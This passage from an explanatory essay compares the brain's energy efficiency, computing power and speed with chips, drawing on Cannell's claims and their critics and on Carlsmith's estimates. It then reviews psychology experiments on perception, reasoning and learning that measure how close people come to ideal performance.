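Cannell's limit depends heavily on the assumption of 8-bit precision. He bases it partly on the precision artificial networks need to learn, but he also cites measurements from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, that put the average synapse nearer 5 bits. That is 32 levels, which would take only about 1,000 particles. He replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy, since each extra bit quadruples the number of particles. He may be right, but his limit then depends on how many very precise synapses there are.

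### What critics found when a prize was offered

Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Cannell called this badly mistaken, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* responds to Cannell. In 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, offered a prize to get the physics checked. More than 100 technical comments followed. He named four winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, but he judged them on whether they brought new arguments and did not rule on who was correct.

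Yudkowsky raised his own objection in the discussion *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. To send one signal across a synapse, a neuron releases about 10,000 molecules and later has to pump them back. Thousands of ions also flood into the receiving cell, which has to pump them out again. These steps all use up energy irreversibly, so he could not see how the whole process could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores and adjusts its own strength, and that doing so precisely takes many particles.

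Another participant agreed that precise multiplication needs much more energy than erasing a bit, but thought Cannell had confused the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation the synapse contributes to thought. The first may be far greater. Simulating every atom of an abacus would take a supercomputer, even though the abacus only adds. This objection is harder to answer than Yudkowsky's, because nobody knows how much of a synapse's detailed behaviour matters to thought.

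The critics' strongest objection was to the calculation about wires. Byrnes, one of the winners, points out in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit over a distance. All the digital information on Earth travels around the sun each year with practically no energy loss. In a chip, the loss comes from charging the wire, and it rises with the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise. Chips therefore use a voltage nearly 1,000 times higher than is needed to convey the signal, and lose nearly a million times more energy.

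Another entry checked Cannell's lowest figure for a wire, 10 femtojoules (10 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, against a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. The cable turns 0.906 watts of a 1-watt input into heat, and it can carry up to 160 billion bits per second according to the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. It therefore loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 1/200 of Cannell's figure. Cannell replied that he had meant the short wires inside chips, and that working cable equipment uses more energy than this calculation suggests. The cable is also as thick as a thumb, which is too thick to be useful inside a skull.

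*Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, also a winning entry, disputed the argument about reliability too, concluding that even reliable erasure does not always need as much energy as Cannell claimed. A barrier has to be high to protect a bit, but a device that raises and lowers it slowly can in principle recover most of the energy. Cannell objected that the calculation averaged over many erasures and did not show how to erase one particular bit reliably.

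Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman, became much more sceptical of Cannell's position and now considers the tile model probably invalid, but he still thinks many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs are sensible. That seems fair, since the critics showed that Cannell's minimum for wires is not a law of nature, but nobody showed how to build better wiring in the space a brain has. Byrnes calculates that chips with ordinary transistors should lose about as much energy as Cannell says, and he doubts that the alternatives will reach commercial production soon. For axons, though, it is doubtful that they are even close to a limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert expects the machinery that carries one bit along an axon to be very far from the theoretical limit.

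### How much computation the brain does

We can avoid some of these difficulties by asking how powerful a computer must be to do everything a brain does. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is probably enough, given the right software.

He gives most weight to an estimate that starts from the signals between cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals pass through synapses each second. He allows 1 FLOP per signal for the simplest model of its effect and up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which produces the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for computing whether each neuron fires, which for 10¹¹ neurons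 again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Learning and other kinds of chemical signalling add more, but he expects them to fit within the same range.

Carlsmith checks this against machines that do part of the brain's work. An efficient image-recognition network needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second. He then guesses what fraction of the brain is doing a similar task and how much better the brain is at it than the network. Scaling up the network's computation by these guesses, which he calls "very made-up", gives between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Estimates based on networks that imitate the retina are higher, from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

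Another estimate starts from energy. In *Brain limits*, Ralph Merkle assumes that about 10 watts go to useful computation and divides this by the energy needed to send an impulse about a millimetre along an axon, roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. This gives 2 × 10¹⁵ steps per second. If each step does about one synapse's worth of work, the estimate is near the middle of Carlsmith's range.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, though a better bridge might use far fewer. He may also have missed something important. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built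 a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

His figures give another way to measure the brain's distance from Landauer's limit. He calculates that an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do about 10²¹ FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, or 10¹⁹ if it used the kind of multiplying circuit found in current chips. If the brain's work is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the gap is four to six orders of magnitude. If it is equivalent to 10¹⁷, the gap is two to four. On these estimates, the gap could be as large as Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude or as small as two.

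We can make the same comparison with actual chips. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX B200, an eight-chip AI server announced in 2024, lists 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 8-bit precision and a maximum power of about 14.3 kilowatts. That speed assumes a shortcut for networks in which many weights are zero. Without the shortcut, the speed is half as high.

| | Operations per second | Power (watts) | Joules per operation |
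|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10¹³ | 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Brain, middle estimate | 10¹⁵ | 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Brain, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| DGX B200, without the shortcut | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 14,300 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

On the low estimate, the server is five times as efficient as the brain, but the brain is 20 times as efficient as the server on the middle estimate and 2,000 times on the high one. A 2026 chip that used half as much energy per operation would change these ratios by a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain. The server's figures are peak rates, and real programs usually achieve less.

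Cannell argues that brains may have the advantage because a synapse stores its strength in the same place that it uses it, so the brain hardly has to move this information. In a computer, the weights are mostly in separate memory chips and have to travel to the processor. If a network the size of a brain had 10¹⁵ bits of weights and moved them 3 centimetres for every step, each step would use about 3,000 joules by his figure for wires, and 100 steps a second would take 300 kilowatts. Engineers could copy the brain's arrangement, and some are trying to.

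### Why efficient brains need not be intelligent

Even if Cannell is right about energy, a rat's brain would probably pass the same tests, as one of his readers argued. It uses the same kinds of synapse and axon as a human brain, and it also has to avoid overheating. But people can do much that rats cannot, so a brain can be close to the limit of energy efficiency and still leave a lot of room for more intelligence.

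Cannell responds that the human brain is mainly a larger version of an ordinary primate brain, and that language made most of the difference. He may well be right. But if more neurons and one new ability can achieve so much with the same kind of parts, we have no reason to assume that a further increase in size, or another new ability, would achieve nothing. To rule out further gains, he would need evidence about what brains do with their computation, which energy measurements cannot provide.

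A machine can also use energy at a rate that no animal could sustain. One contributor to the prize discussion imagined an AI that matched a person but used 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times as much power as a human brain. An ancestor of ours with such a brain would have starved within hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the AI's electricity would cost about $3 an hour, which is less than the minimum wage in many places.

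Cannell largely agrees, but notes that energy still matters for robots, which have to carry their own supply, and for running very large numbers of machines. He puts the world's power production at less than 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million AIs that use 20 kilowatts each. Efficiency therefore affects how many machines people can run and what they cost, but we can't infer from it how capable a single machine can be.

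### What stops brains from being larger

Several limits on the brain, including the speed of its signals, come from its materials. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Many axons are much slower, and at 1 metre per second a signal takes a tenth of a second to cover the same distance. In a brain twice as wide, these delays would double unless the axons became faster.

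Axons with an insulating sheath conduct faster if they are thicker, roughly in proportion to their diameter. But doubling an axon's thickness quadruples the space it takes up, which makes the brain larger still. Thinner axons would save space and energy, but according to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, they are already nearly as thin as they can be. The channels that let ions through the membrane sometimes open at random, and in a thinner axon this would too often set off a signal when the neuron was not supposed to fire.

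Neurons can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, but on average they fire far less often, probably because every pulse uses energy. If half of the brain's 20 watts goes to signaling, firing ten times as often would raise the total to about 110 watts, which is more than the whole body uses at rest. The body would also have to get rid of the extra heat.

Cannell argues that cooling helps explain the brain's size, since a smaller brain using the same power would have less surface through which to lose heat. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium. A critic pointed out that his formula applies to objects that lose heat only by radiation, whereas blood carries heat away from the brain. Cannell replied that he had meant the temperature without blood cooling, and that this was not one of his main claims. A compact brain would still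 be harder to cool, but the calculation does not establish how small it could be.

A larger brain might not always be useful. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits of information over a lifetime, after compression, and that the brain's synapses can store about the same amount. If so, a much larger memory might stay partly empty. The estimate is rough because he has to guess how far the brain can compress what the eyes see. It also covers only one person's experience, whereas a machine can learn from the records of millions of people.

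Whales give some idea of what happens when head size is less limited. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cerebral cortex, almost twice as many as a person by Cannell's figures, but it has not developed a civilisation. Having more neurons is clearly not enough on its own, though we can't tell how much of this is due to the whale's intelligence, because it also has no hands and lives in the sea.

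Few of these limits apply to a computer. Electrical signals in wires travel at about half the speed of light, so they could cross a building 100 metres wide in less than a microsecond. That is less than a thousandth of the time the fastest signal takes to cross a brain. Switches and other equipment add to the delay, but a machine can still be much larger than a brain before distance slows it as much.

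### When faster parts give faster thought

Computer chips go through about a billion cycles per second, so their parts work about a million times faster than neurons. Faster parts don't necessarily speed up thought by the same factor. If they did, a machine as intelligent as a person would get through a century of thought in less than an hour.

This would be true if the machine did the same steps as a brain, in the same order, with nothing else to wait for. A person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second. A neuron needs around 10 milliseconds to collect a few signals and pass on the result, so the brain must recognise the object in only about ten steps. It can do this because billions of neurons work at the same time. A machine with fewer parts has to do much of this work one piece after another, which uses up some of its speed advantage.

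Memory is often a tighter limit than computing power. Cannell estimated that one graphics chip from 2021 had enough computing power to run a network the size of a brain at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Someone who linked 1,000 chips to hold the network could run about 1,000 copies of it at once. The faster electronics would then provide many thinkers, each working at about human speed.

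The DGX B200 server can read about 64 trillion bytes per second from its memory. A language model with a trillion one-byte weights, all of which it uses for every token, can therefore produce at most 64 tokens per second in a single text, however fast the arithmetic is. The server can work on many other texts during the same pass through the weights, so its total output can be far higher. Engineers can speed up a single text with models that use only some of their weights for each token, or with more chips and faster memory.

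Cannell goes further, arguing from the brain's small number of steps that even a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware at the same clock rate. Both could still be far faster than a living brain. He estimates that running an artificial brain at 1,000 times the speed of a living one would take about 10 kilowatts if its parts were as efficient as ours, which is less than the DGX B200's maximum power draw. Nobody has built such hardware, but his argument does not rule out a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person.

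How much this would help depends on the task. If a fraction p of the time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If thought were a million times faster, a mathematician who spends 99 per cent of a project thinking could finish it in just over a hundredth of the time, but a biologist who spends half of a project waiting for cells to grow would still need at least half the time. She could use the wait to plan better experiments or work on other projects.

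## What psychology experiments show about perception and reasoning

For some tasks, psychologists can directly test how well people use the information that reaches them, which measurements of energy and speed don't show. They calculate the best result anyone could get from that information, then see how close people come. They call the imaginary perfect performer an ideal observer.

Suppose one bag of balls is 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue, and another is the reverse. A player sees one ball from a bag chosen at random and has to say which bag it came from. The best policy is to name the bag with more balls of that colour, which is right 70 per cent of the time. No player, however intelligent, can do better over many rounds, because one ball gives no more information. If the player sees three balls, each returned before the next draw, the best possible score rises to 78 per cent. Comparing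 a player's score with the best possible score therefore separates errors that nobody could avoid from errors that come from using the information badly.

### Seeing a single photon

A photon is the smallest amount of light. Experiments since the 1940s have suggested that people can see flashes of fewer than ten photons, which makes the eye comparable to the best artificial detectors, according to *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*. But ordinary lamps and lasers emit a random number of photons, so researchers could not be sure how many reached the eye in each flash.

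In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues solved this problem with a crystal that produces photons in pairs. A camera caught one photon of a pair, which showed that the other was on its way to the subject's eye. Three men in their twenties first sat in the dark for about 40 minutes. On each trial, they heard two beeps 0.8 seconds apart and chose the one they thought had come with a photon. The camera registered exactly one pair in 2,420 of the 30,767 trials. On those trials, the men chose correctly 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

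This sounds unimpressive, but the ceiling was very low. Most photons disappeared in the equipment or the eye, and the researchers estimate that only about 6 per cent of these trials produced a signal in the retina. A perfect observer would be right on those trials and would have to guess on the other 94 per cent:

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.53

The men therefore achieved about half the possible improvement over guessing. But the margin of error is one percentage point, so the true share could be much smaller or larger.

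The overall result also just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The trials on which the men felt most confident, where they were right 60 per cent of the time, provide better evidence, but none of the three had significant results on his own. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* gives a wider range of estimates for the faintest visible flash, from a few absorbed photons to several tens, and notes that one of the retina's pathways removes almost all signals from single photons. Human vision is clearly close to the physical limit in very dim light, but it is less certain that people can see just one photon.

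### Combining sight and touch

A person who holds a small block while looking at it has two estimates of its size, and both contain random errors. The best way to combine them is to take an average that gives more weight to the more reliable sense. If the errors of sight have a standard deviation of σₛ and those of touch σₜ, the ideal weight for sight is

w = (1/σₛ²) / (1/σₛ² + 1/σₜ²)

and touch gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. For example, suppose the standard deviation is 2 millimetres for sight and 4 for touch. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the block looks 58 millimetres tall and feels 52, the best estimate is

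0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 52 = 56.8 millimetres

The standard deviation of this combined estimate is about 1.8 millimetres, so it is more reliable than either sense alone.

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people do this. Four observers judged the height of a bar about 55 millimetres tall, which they saw as a three-dimensional image and felt through two devices that pushed back against a finger and thumb. The researchers first measured how well each observer could compare heights by sight alone and by touch alone. By touch, observers could reliably tell bars apart if their heights differed by about 8.5 per cent. By sight, they needed a difference of 4 per cent when the image was clear and 20 per cent when the researchers added the most visual noise.

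The formula predicts that the weight for sight should fall from about 0.82 with the clear image to 0.15 with the noisiest one. The researchers then made the bar look up to 6 millimetres taller or shorter than it felt, and none of the observers noticed the mismatch. The observers relied less on sight as the noise increased, by about as much as the formula predicted. Using both senses also improved their precision by about the predicted amount. The noise changed at random between trials, so they must have adjusted the weights within the one second they saw each bar.

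The study tested only four people, and people may ignore one sense when the two senses disagree by much more. But it is good evidence of near-perfect performance, because the researchers made their predictions from separate measurements. Ernst and Banks point out that the brain need not calculate any weights. If some neurons respond to seen heights and others to felt heights, multiplying the two patterns of activity would give nearly the same answer.

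### Where perception falls short

*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018), however, reviews eight classes of perceptual decision in which people do worse than an ideal observer. For example, people set the wrong threshold for saying they have seen something, trade speed against accuracy poorly, or have the wrong amount of confidence in their answers. Even the combination of senses is not always ideal. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* lists eight studies in which people gave one source of information too much weight.

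People seem to do especially badly when there are more than two possible answers, as there usually are outside the laboratory. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four experiments on this. In one, people briefly saw circles in four colours and had to name the most common colour. Sometimes they learned afterwards that only two of the colours were possible answers. This helped them less than it would have if they had still had evidence about all four. Yeon and Rahnev conclude that most of the information from the senses is lost before people decide.

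Rahnev and Denison want researchers to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models of how people decide. This is sensible for explaining perception, but working out how much better a machine could do still requires knowing how far people are from the best possible performance.

### Memory, belief and choice

In *Kluge*, Marcus draws most of his evidence from memory and reasoning. Human memory depends on context, so a familiar smell or place can bring back something a person could not recall a minute earlier. In a classic 1975 experiment, Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley had 16 divers learn lists of words either on land or under water. The divers recalled about 12 of 36 words when tested where they had learned the list, and 8 or 9 when tested in the other setting. Jaap Murre repeated the experiment in 2021 but did not find the effect.

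Marcus also argues that people notice and remember evidence for what they already believe, and that their choices depend on irrelevant details. In one of his examples, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people in 1981 how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When the same programme was described as leaving 400 people to die, only 22 per cent chose it over the same gamble. If only the number of survivors matters, at least one of these preferences must be a mistake.

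These examples show more clearly that people make errors than that the mind is a kludge. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* argues that Marcus usually ends a chapter by blaming a newer deliberate system on top of an older reflexive one, without tracing how evolution produced the problem. Several experiments in the book have also failed to replicate, including one in which words about old age supposedly made people walk more slowly, but later researchers have replicated the disease problem many times.

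### An experiment on probability

In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky published an experiment that tested people against an exact rule. They told one group that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse, 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each person described was an engineer. One described a conservative, careful man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

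The correct way to combine the description with the numbers is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to write with odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how much more likely the description would be for an engineer than for a lawyer. Both groups read the same words, so it should be the same for both. Before reading, the odds that the person is an engineer are 30 to 70 in one group and 70 to 30 in the other, so the second group's final odds should be about 5.4 times as high. If the first group answers 50 per cent, the second should answer about 84 per cent.

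The actual averages were 50 and 55 per cent. One description deliberately gave a man's age, marriage and general ability but nothing that distinguished engineers from lawyers. Both groups gave him a 50 per cent chance of being an engineer, regardless of the proportions. Yet the same people used the proportions correctly when asked about someone drawn at random with no description, so they understood the proportions but ignored them when they had a description to think about.

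*Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* lists several proposed explanations for such errors, including low stakes, lack of experience and how the experimenter presents the problem. Presentation matters. In 1988, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues let people draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, and their answers moved closer to Bayes' rule. In 1995, he and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solved 46 per cent of a set of probability problems when they saw counts, such as 8 out of 1,000, but only 16 per cent when they saw the same information as percentages. Even with counts, people got more than half of the problems wrong.

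### Working memory and the ten-bit estimate

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using. *Artificial Stupidity* recounts George Miller's 1956 estimate that it can hold seven items, give or take two. Nelson Cowan later argued for about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. This limit explains much of people's difficulty with mental arithmetic. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by the school method takes 64 single-digit multiplications, and a person has to keep track of the results. Most adults can do this on paper, so the difficulty of doing it mentally is mainly in remembering those results.

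People also take in and act on information slowly, at about 10 bits per second according to Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). Their simplest calculation uses a fast typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. Typists are much slower when the letters are random, which suggests that they rely on this predictability.

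Typing might be slow just because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, and one champion memorised his cube in 5.5 seconds:

65 / 5.5 ≈ 12 bits per second

The record holder for memorising ones and zeros managed 1,467 digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second, while the light-sensitive cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

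The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order of magnitude, since the estimates that Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 to 50, with reading at 28 to 45. They list speech at 39 but listening at 13, partly because the two calculations allow for different amounts of predictability in language. A phone that photographs a page of digits captures far more than a memory champion can learn in five minutes, so people fall far below the ceiling on any of these estimates.

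Critics mostly dispute what the estimate covers. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright and help them recover when they trip. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, adds that the calculation counts only choices that change the outcome, so turning one face of a cube counts as a single choice even though it takes precise control of many muscles. Jiang also notes that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out that the brain forms plans faster than the body carries them out.

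At the estimated 10 bits per second, a person who learned without sleeping for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Cannell's estimate of a lifetime's input is about 30,000 times as large. He counts what the senses take in after compression, whereas Zheng and Meister count what people can show they have perceived or remembered. They argue that unconscious learning adds little, because kittens raised among vertical stripes needed only about two bits to learn which angles were common. But that is a simple thing to learn, and learning to recognise faces or voices could require much more.

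Zheng and Meister think much of the slowness comes from doing one thing at a time. The ear handles many frequencies at once, yet a person at a party can follow only one conversation. Chess grandmasters also consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage. Their explanation is that the first brains steered small animals through the sea, and an animal can go in only one direction at a time. Human thought may have inherited this restriction by reusing the same machinery. If so, the restriction is a better candidate for a true kludge than most of Marcus's examples, but nobody has yet shown how it works in the brain.

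### Whether biases make good use of a limited mind

An ideal reasoner has unlimited time and memory, so many psychologists think it is the wrong standard for people. In 1990, John Anderson proposed explaining the mind by working out which behaviour would best serve its goals in its usual environment. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a version of this idea called resource rationality, which they set out in a 2020 review. Among the strategies that a brain can carry out, the rational one maximises

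expected benefit of the decision − cost of the time and effort

On this view, many biases are side effects of strategies that save more than they lose.

Consider a person who has to guess which of two lights will come on next. The left light comes on 70 per cent of the time, in no particular order. Always choosing left would be right 70 per cent of the time, but many people choose left on only about 70 per cent of trials. Their success rate is then

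0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Edward Vul and colleagues suggested in 2014 that people often decide by imagining a few outcomes and going with the majority. Someone who imagines just one outcome would choose left 70 per cent of the time, which is exactly this bias. Suppose that each guess takes 10 seconds, plus 1 second for every outcome the person imagines:

| Outcomes imagined | Correct | Seconds per guess | Correct guesses per minute |
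|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 11 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 13 | 2.8 |
| 99 | 70% | 109 | 0.4 |

Imagining one outcome gives the most correct guesses per minute. More thought would make each guess better but leave time for fewer guesses.

This is a good explanation when each decision is new. It is less convincing for the lights, because a person who has noticed that the left one comes on more often can choose it every time without imagining anything. David Shanks and colleagues found in 2002 that most people end up choosing almost perfectly if they get feedback, payment and a lot of practice. So people made at least part of the original error because they hadn't found a strategy that was both easier and better.

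A more general worry is that a researcher can explain any error by assuming suitable penalties for time, effort or mistakes afterwards. Critics have made a similar complaint about claims that perception is optimal. Researchers can avoid this by making new predictions. For example, when people estimate a quantity after seeing an arbitrary number, their answers tend to stay too close to that number. Resource rationality predicts that this bias should grow when people lose more by taking time and shrink when they lose more by making mistakes. Lieder and colleagues reported both effects in 2018. The disease problem is harder to explain this way, because it is unclear what effort people save by preferring a programme only when its description mentions survivors.

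Even if resource rationality is correct, a strategy that is best for a thinker with few resources may be a poor one for a thinker with many. If the person in the example could imagine outcomes ten times as fast, the best number to imagine would rise from one to seven, and about 65 per cent of guesses would be correct. A much faster thinker could get very close to 70 per cent but not exceed it. So the better this theory explains human errors by limited resources, the more reason there is to expect a machine with greater resources to avoid them.

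### Old skills and new ones

People come closest to the best possible performance in simple perceptual tasks, and fall much further short in arithmetic, probability and memorising lists. But part of this difference comes from the standards psychologists use. Ernst and Banks compared their observers with an ideal observer who had the same imprecise eyes and hands, though a cheap ruler would have measured the bar far more accurately than either. The experiment with engineers and lawyers instead used exact arithmetic as the standard, with no allowance for the limits of human memory.

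*Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* avoids some of this problem by testing both kinds of difficulty in one task. People judged the average tilt of a group of striped patches. When the patches were fainter, people adjusted almost ideally to the extra uncertainty. When the tilts were more varied, and so harder to average, people became overconfident and ignored useful information about which answers were common. The researchers' explanation is that people allow for errors in what they see but not in how they combine it. If that is right, the difference between sensing information and combining it may matter more than the age of a skill.

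Memory also complicates the idea that old abilities are good and new ones are bad. Remembering is far older than arithmetic, yet people are terrible at memorising random digits. Memory champions do much better by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the items along the route, which turns a modern task into the much older one of remembering where things are.

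## One general learning method or many special parts

People can learn chess, Latin and computer programming, although none of these existed when the human brain evolved. Their brains may use a general learning method that works on almost any subject, or they may contain many specialised mechanisms that evolved for older purposes and that people combine to learn new skills.

### The case for a general method

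In 1978, the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that nearly every part of the cerebral cortex has similar layers of cells grouped into narrow columns, whether it deals with sight, touch or movement. He suggested that every part performs the same basic operation, and that an area's job depends mainly on its connections. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the idea of a single learning algorithm back to Mountcastle's discovery. In Cannell's version, abilities such as recognising a face or planning a route are software that the brain creates by learning.

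Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units that start with random connections and learn from there. His main evidence is how much people can do with the same brain design. They invented farming, science and rockets without any change to it, and a person can learn to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice.

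One objection is that if the method were so simple, someone would have found it after decades of work and billions of dollars. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can be hard to find. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, for example, until Judea Pearl and others produced an elegant framework. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen adds that natural selection turned out to be a simple explanation for the enormous variety of living things. These examples show that a simple method could exist, but they are not evidence that it does. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which reposts a WIRED report, one team looking for such a method hopes to build a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less, but has not yet worked out how.

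### The case for many special parts

Tooby and Leda Cosmides, his fellow founder of evolutionary psychology, hold the opposite view. Tooby's "iron law of intelligence" is that any program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. A brain is tiny compared with the world it deals with, so its programs need shortcuts, and a shortcut that works for judging distances may be useless for judging people. He therefore called the mind's specialised programs "idiot savants", each brilliant at one thing.

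An experiment with rats shows what he had in mind. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweet water from a spout that also set off lights and clicks, then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had fallen ill later avoided the sweet taste but not the lights and clicks, while the shocked rats did the reverse. A learner with no inborn expectations should have come to avoid both signals after either outcome. The rats' bias is useful because bad food causes illness, but it would mislead them if lights caused illness instead.

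Cosmides looked for something similar in human reasoning. In a standard puzzle, people see four cards and decide which to turn over to check a rule, such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Fewer than a quarter usually choose correctly. In her experiments, published in 1989, about three quarters chose correctly when the rule concerned who was entitled to a benefit. Cosmides and Tooby argue that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats. But people also do well with rules about safety, and children get years of practice with rules about what they may do, so the experiments do not show that the skill is inborn.

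Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean apply the idea of special parts to the cortex in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014). They suggest that the cortex, though it looks uniform, may contain many different basic operations that the brain reuses in different combinations.

Hanson's version explains why a collection of special parts might be so versatile. He compares the brain to a single-celled organism, which can live in many environments because it makes far more kinds of enzyme than it needs in any one of them. A brain might likewise have a very large set of mental modules and learn which combinations work for each task. If an injury destroyed some modules, the brain could often find another combination. This weakens Byrnes's main argument, since a large enough set of modules could also let people with the same brain design invent both farming and rockets.

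### What the rewired ferrets showed

Ferrets are born so immature that the nerve fibres from their eyes are still growing into the brain. From the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues used this to test whether cortex that normally handles sound could learn to handle sight. In newborn ferrets, they damaged the places where fibres from the eye usually end, and cut off signals from the ears to the thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the relay for sound, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eye.

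Jitendra Sharma and colleagues reported in 2000 that many cells in this rewired cortex responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. Cells with similar preferences lay near one another, though the arrangement was less orderly than in normal visual cortex.

In a companion study, Laurie von Melchner and colleagues tested whether the ferrets could see with their rewired auditory cortex. They rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light. During training, only the normal side of the brain received signals from the light. When the researchers showed the light to the rewired side after training, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light. The ferrets stopped doing this after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, so they must have been using it to see.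 Their sight through the rewired cortex had been blurrier than normal.

This is strong evidence that the signals an area receives help determine what it does, but weaker evidence that the cortex can learn anything. In *The Blank Slate* (2002), Steven Pinker suggests that sight and hearing may need similar computations, since the brain could treat different pitches much like different positions in space. A circuit for one might then work reasonably well for the other. The blurry sight also doesn't settle whether auditory cortex has its own inborn features. Cannell thinks the crude surgery could explain the blurriness.

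In 2011, Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned the brains of two blind men who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. The echoes activated areas that normally process vision.

### Why brain areas appear in the same places

Critics who doubt that the cortex is so flexible point out that almost everyone recognises faces with the same small area. They also note that some people with lifelong face blindness never learn to recognise faces well, even though they have plenty of other cortex to use. Cannell answers that much of the layout may depend on where signals arrive, since the area closest to the signals from the eyes will naturally become visual.

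Reading is a good test of this answer because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a special area for it. Yet readers of very different scripts recognise words with roughly the same small area on the left side of the brain. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections in this part of a child's brain at five predicted which spot would respond to words at eight. An area can therefore serve the same function in everyone without having evolved for it.

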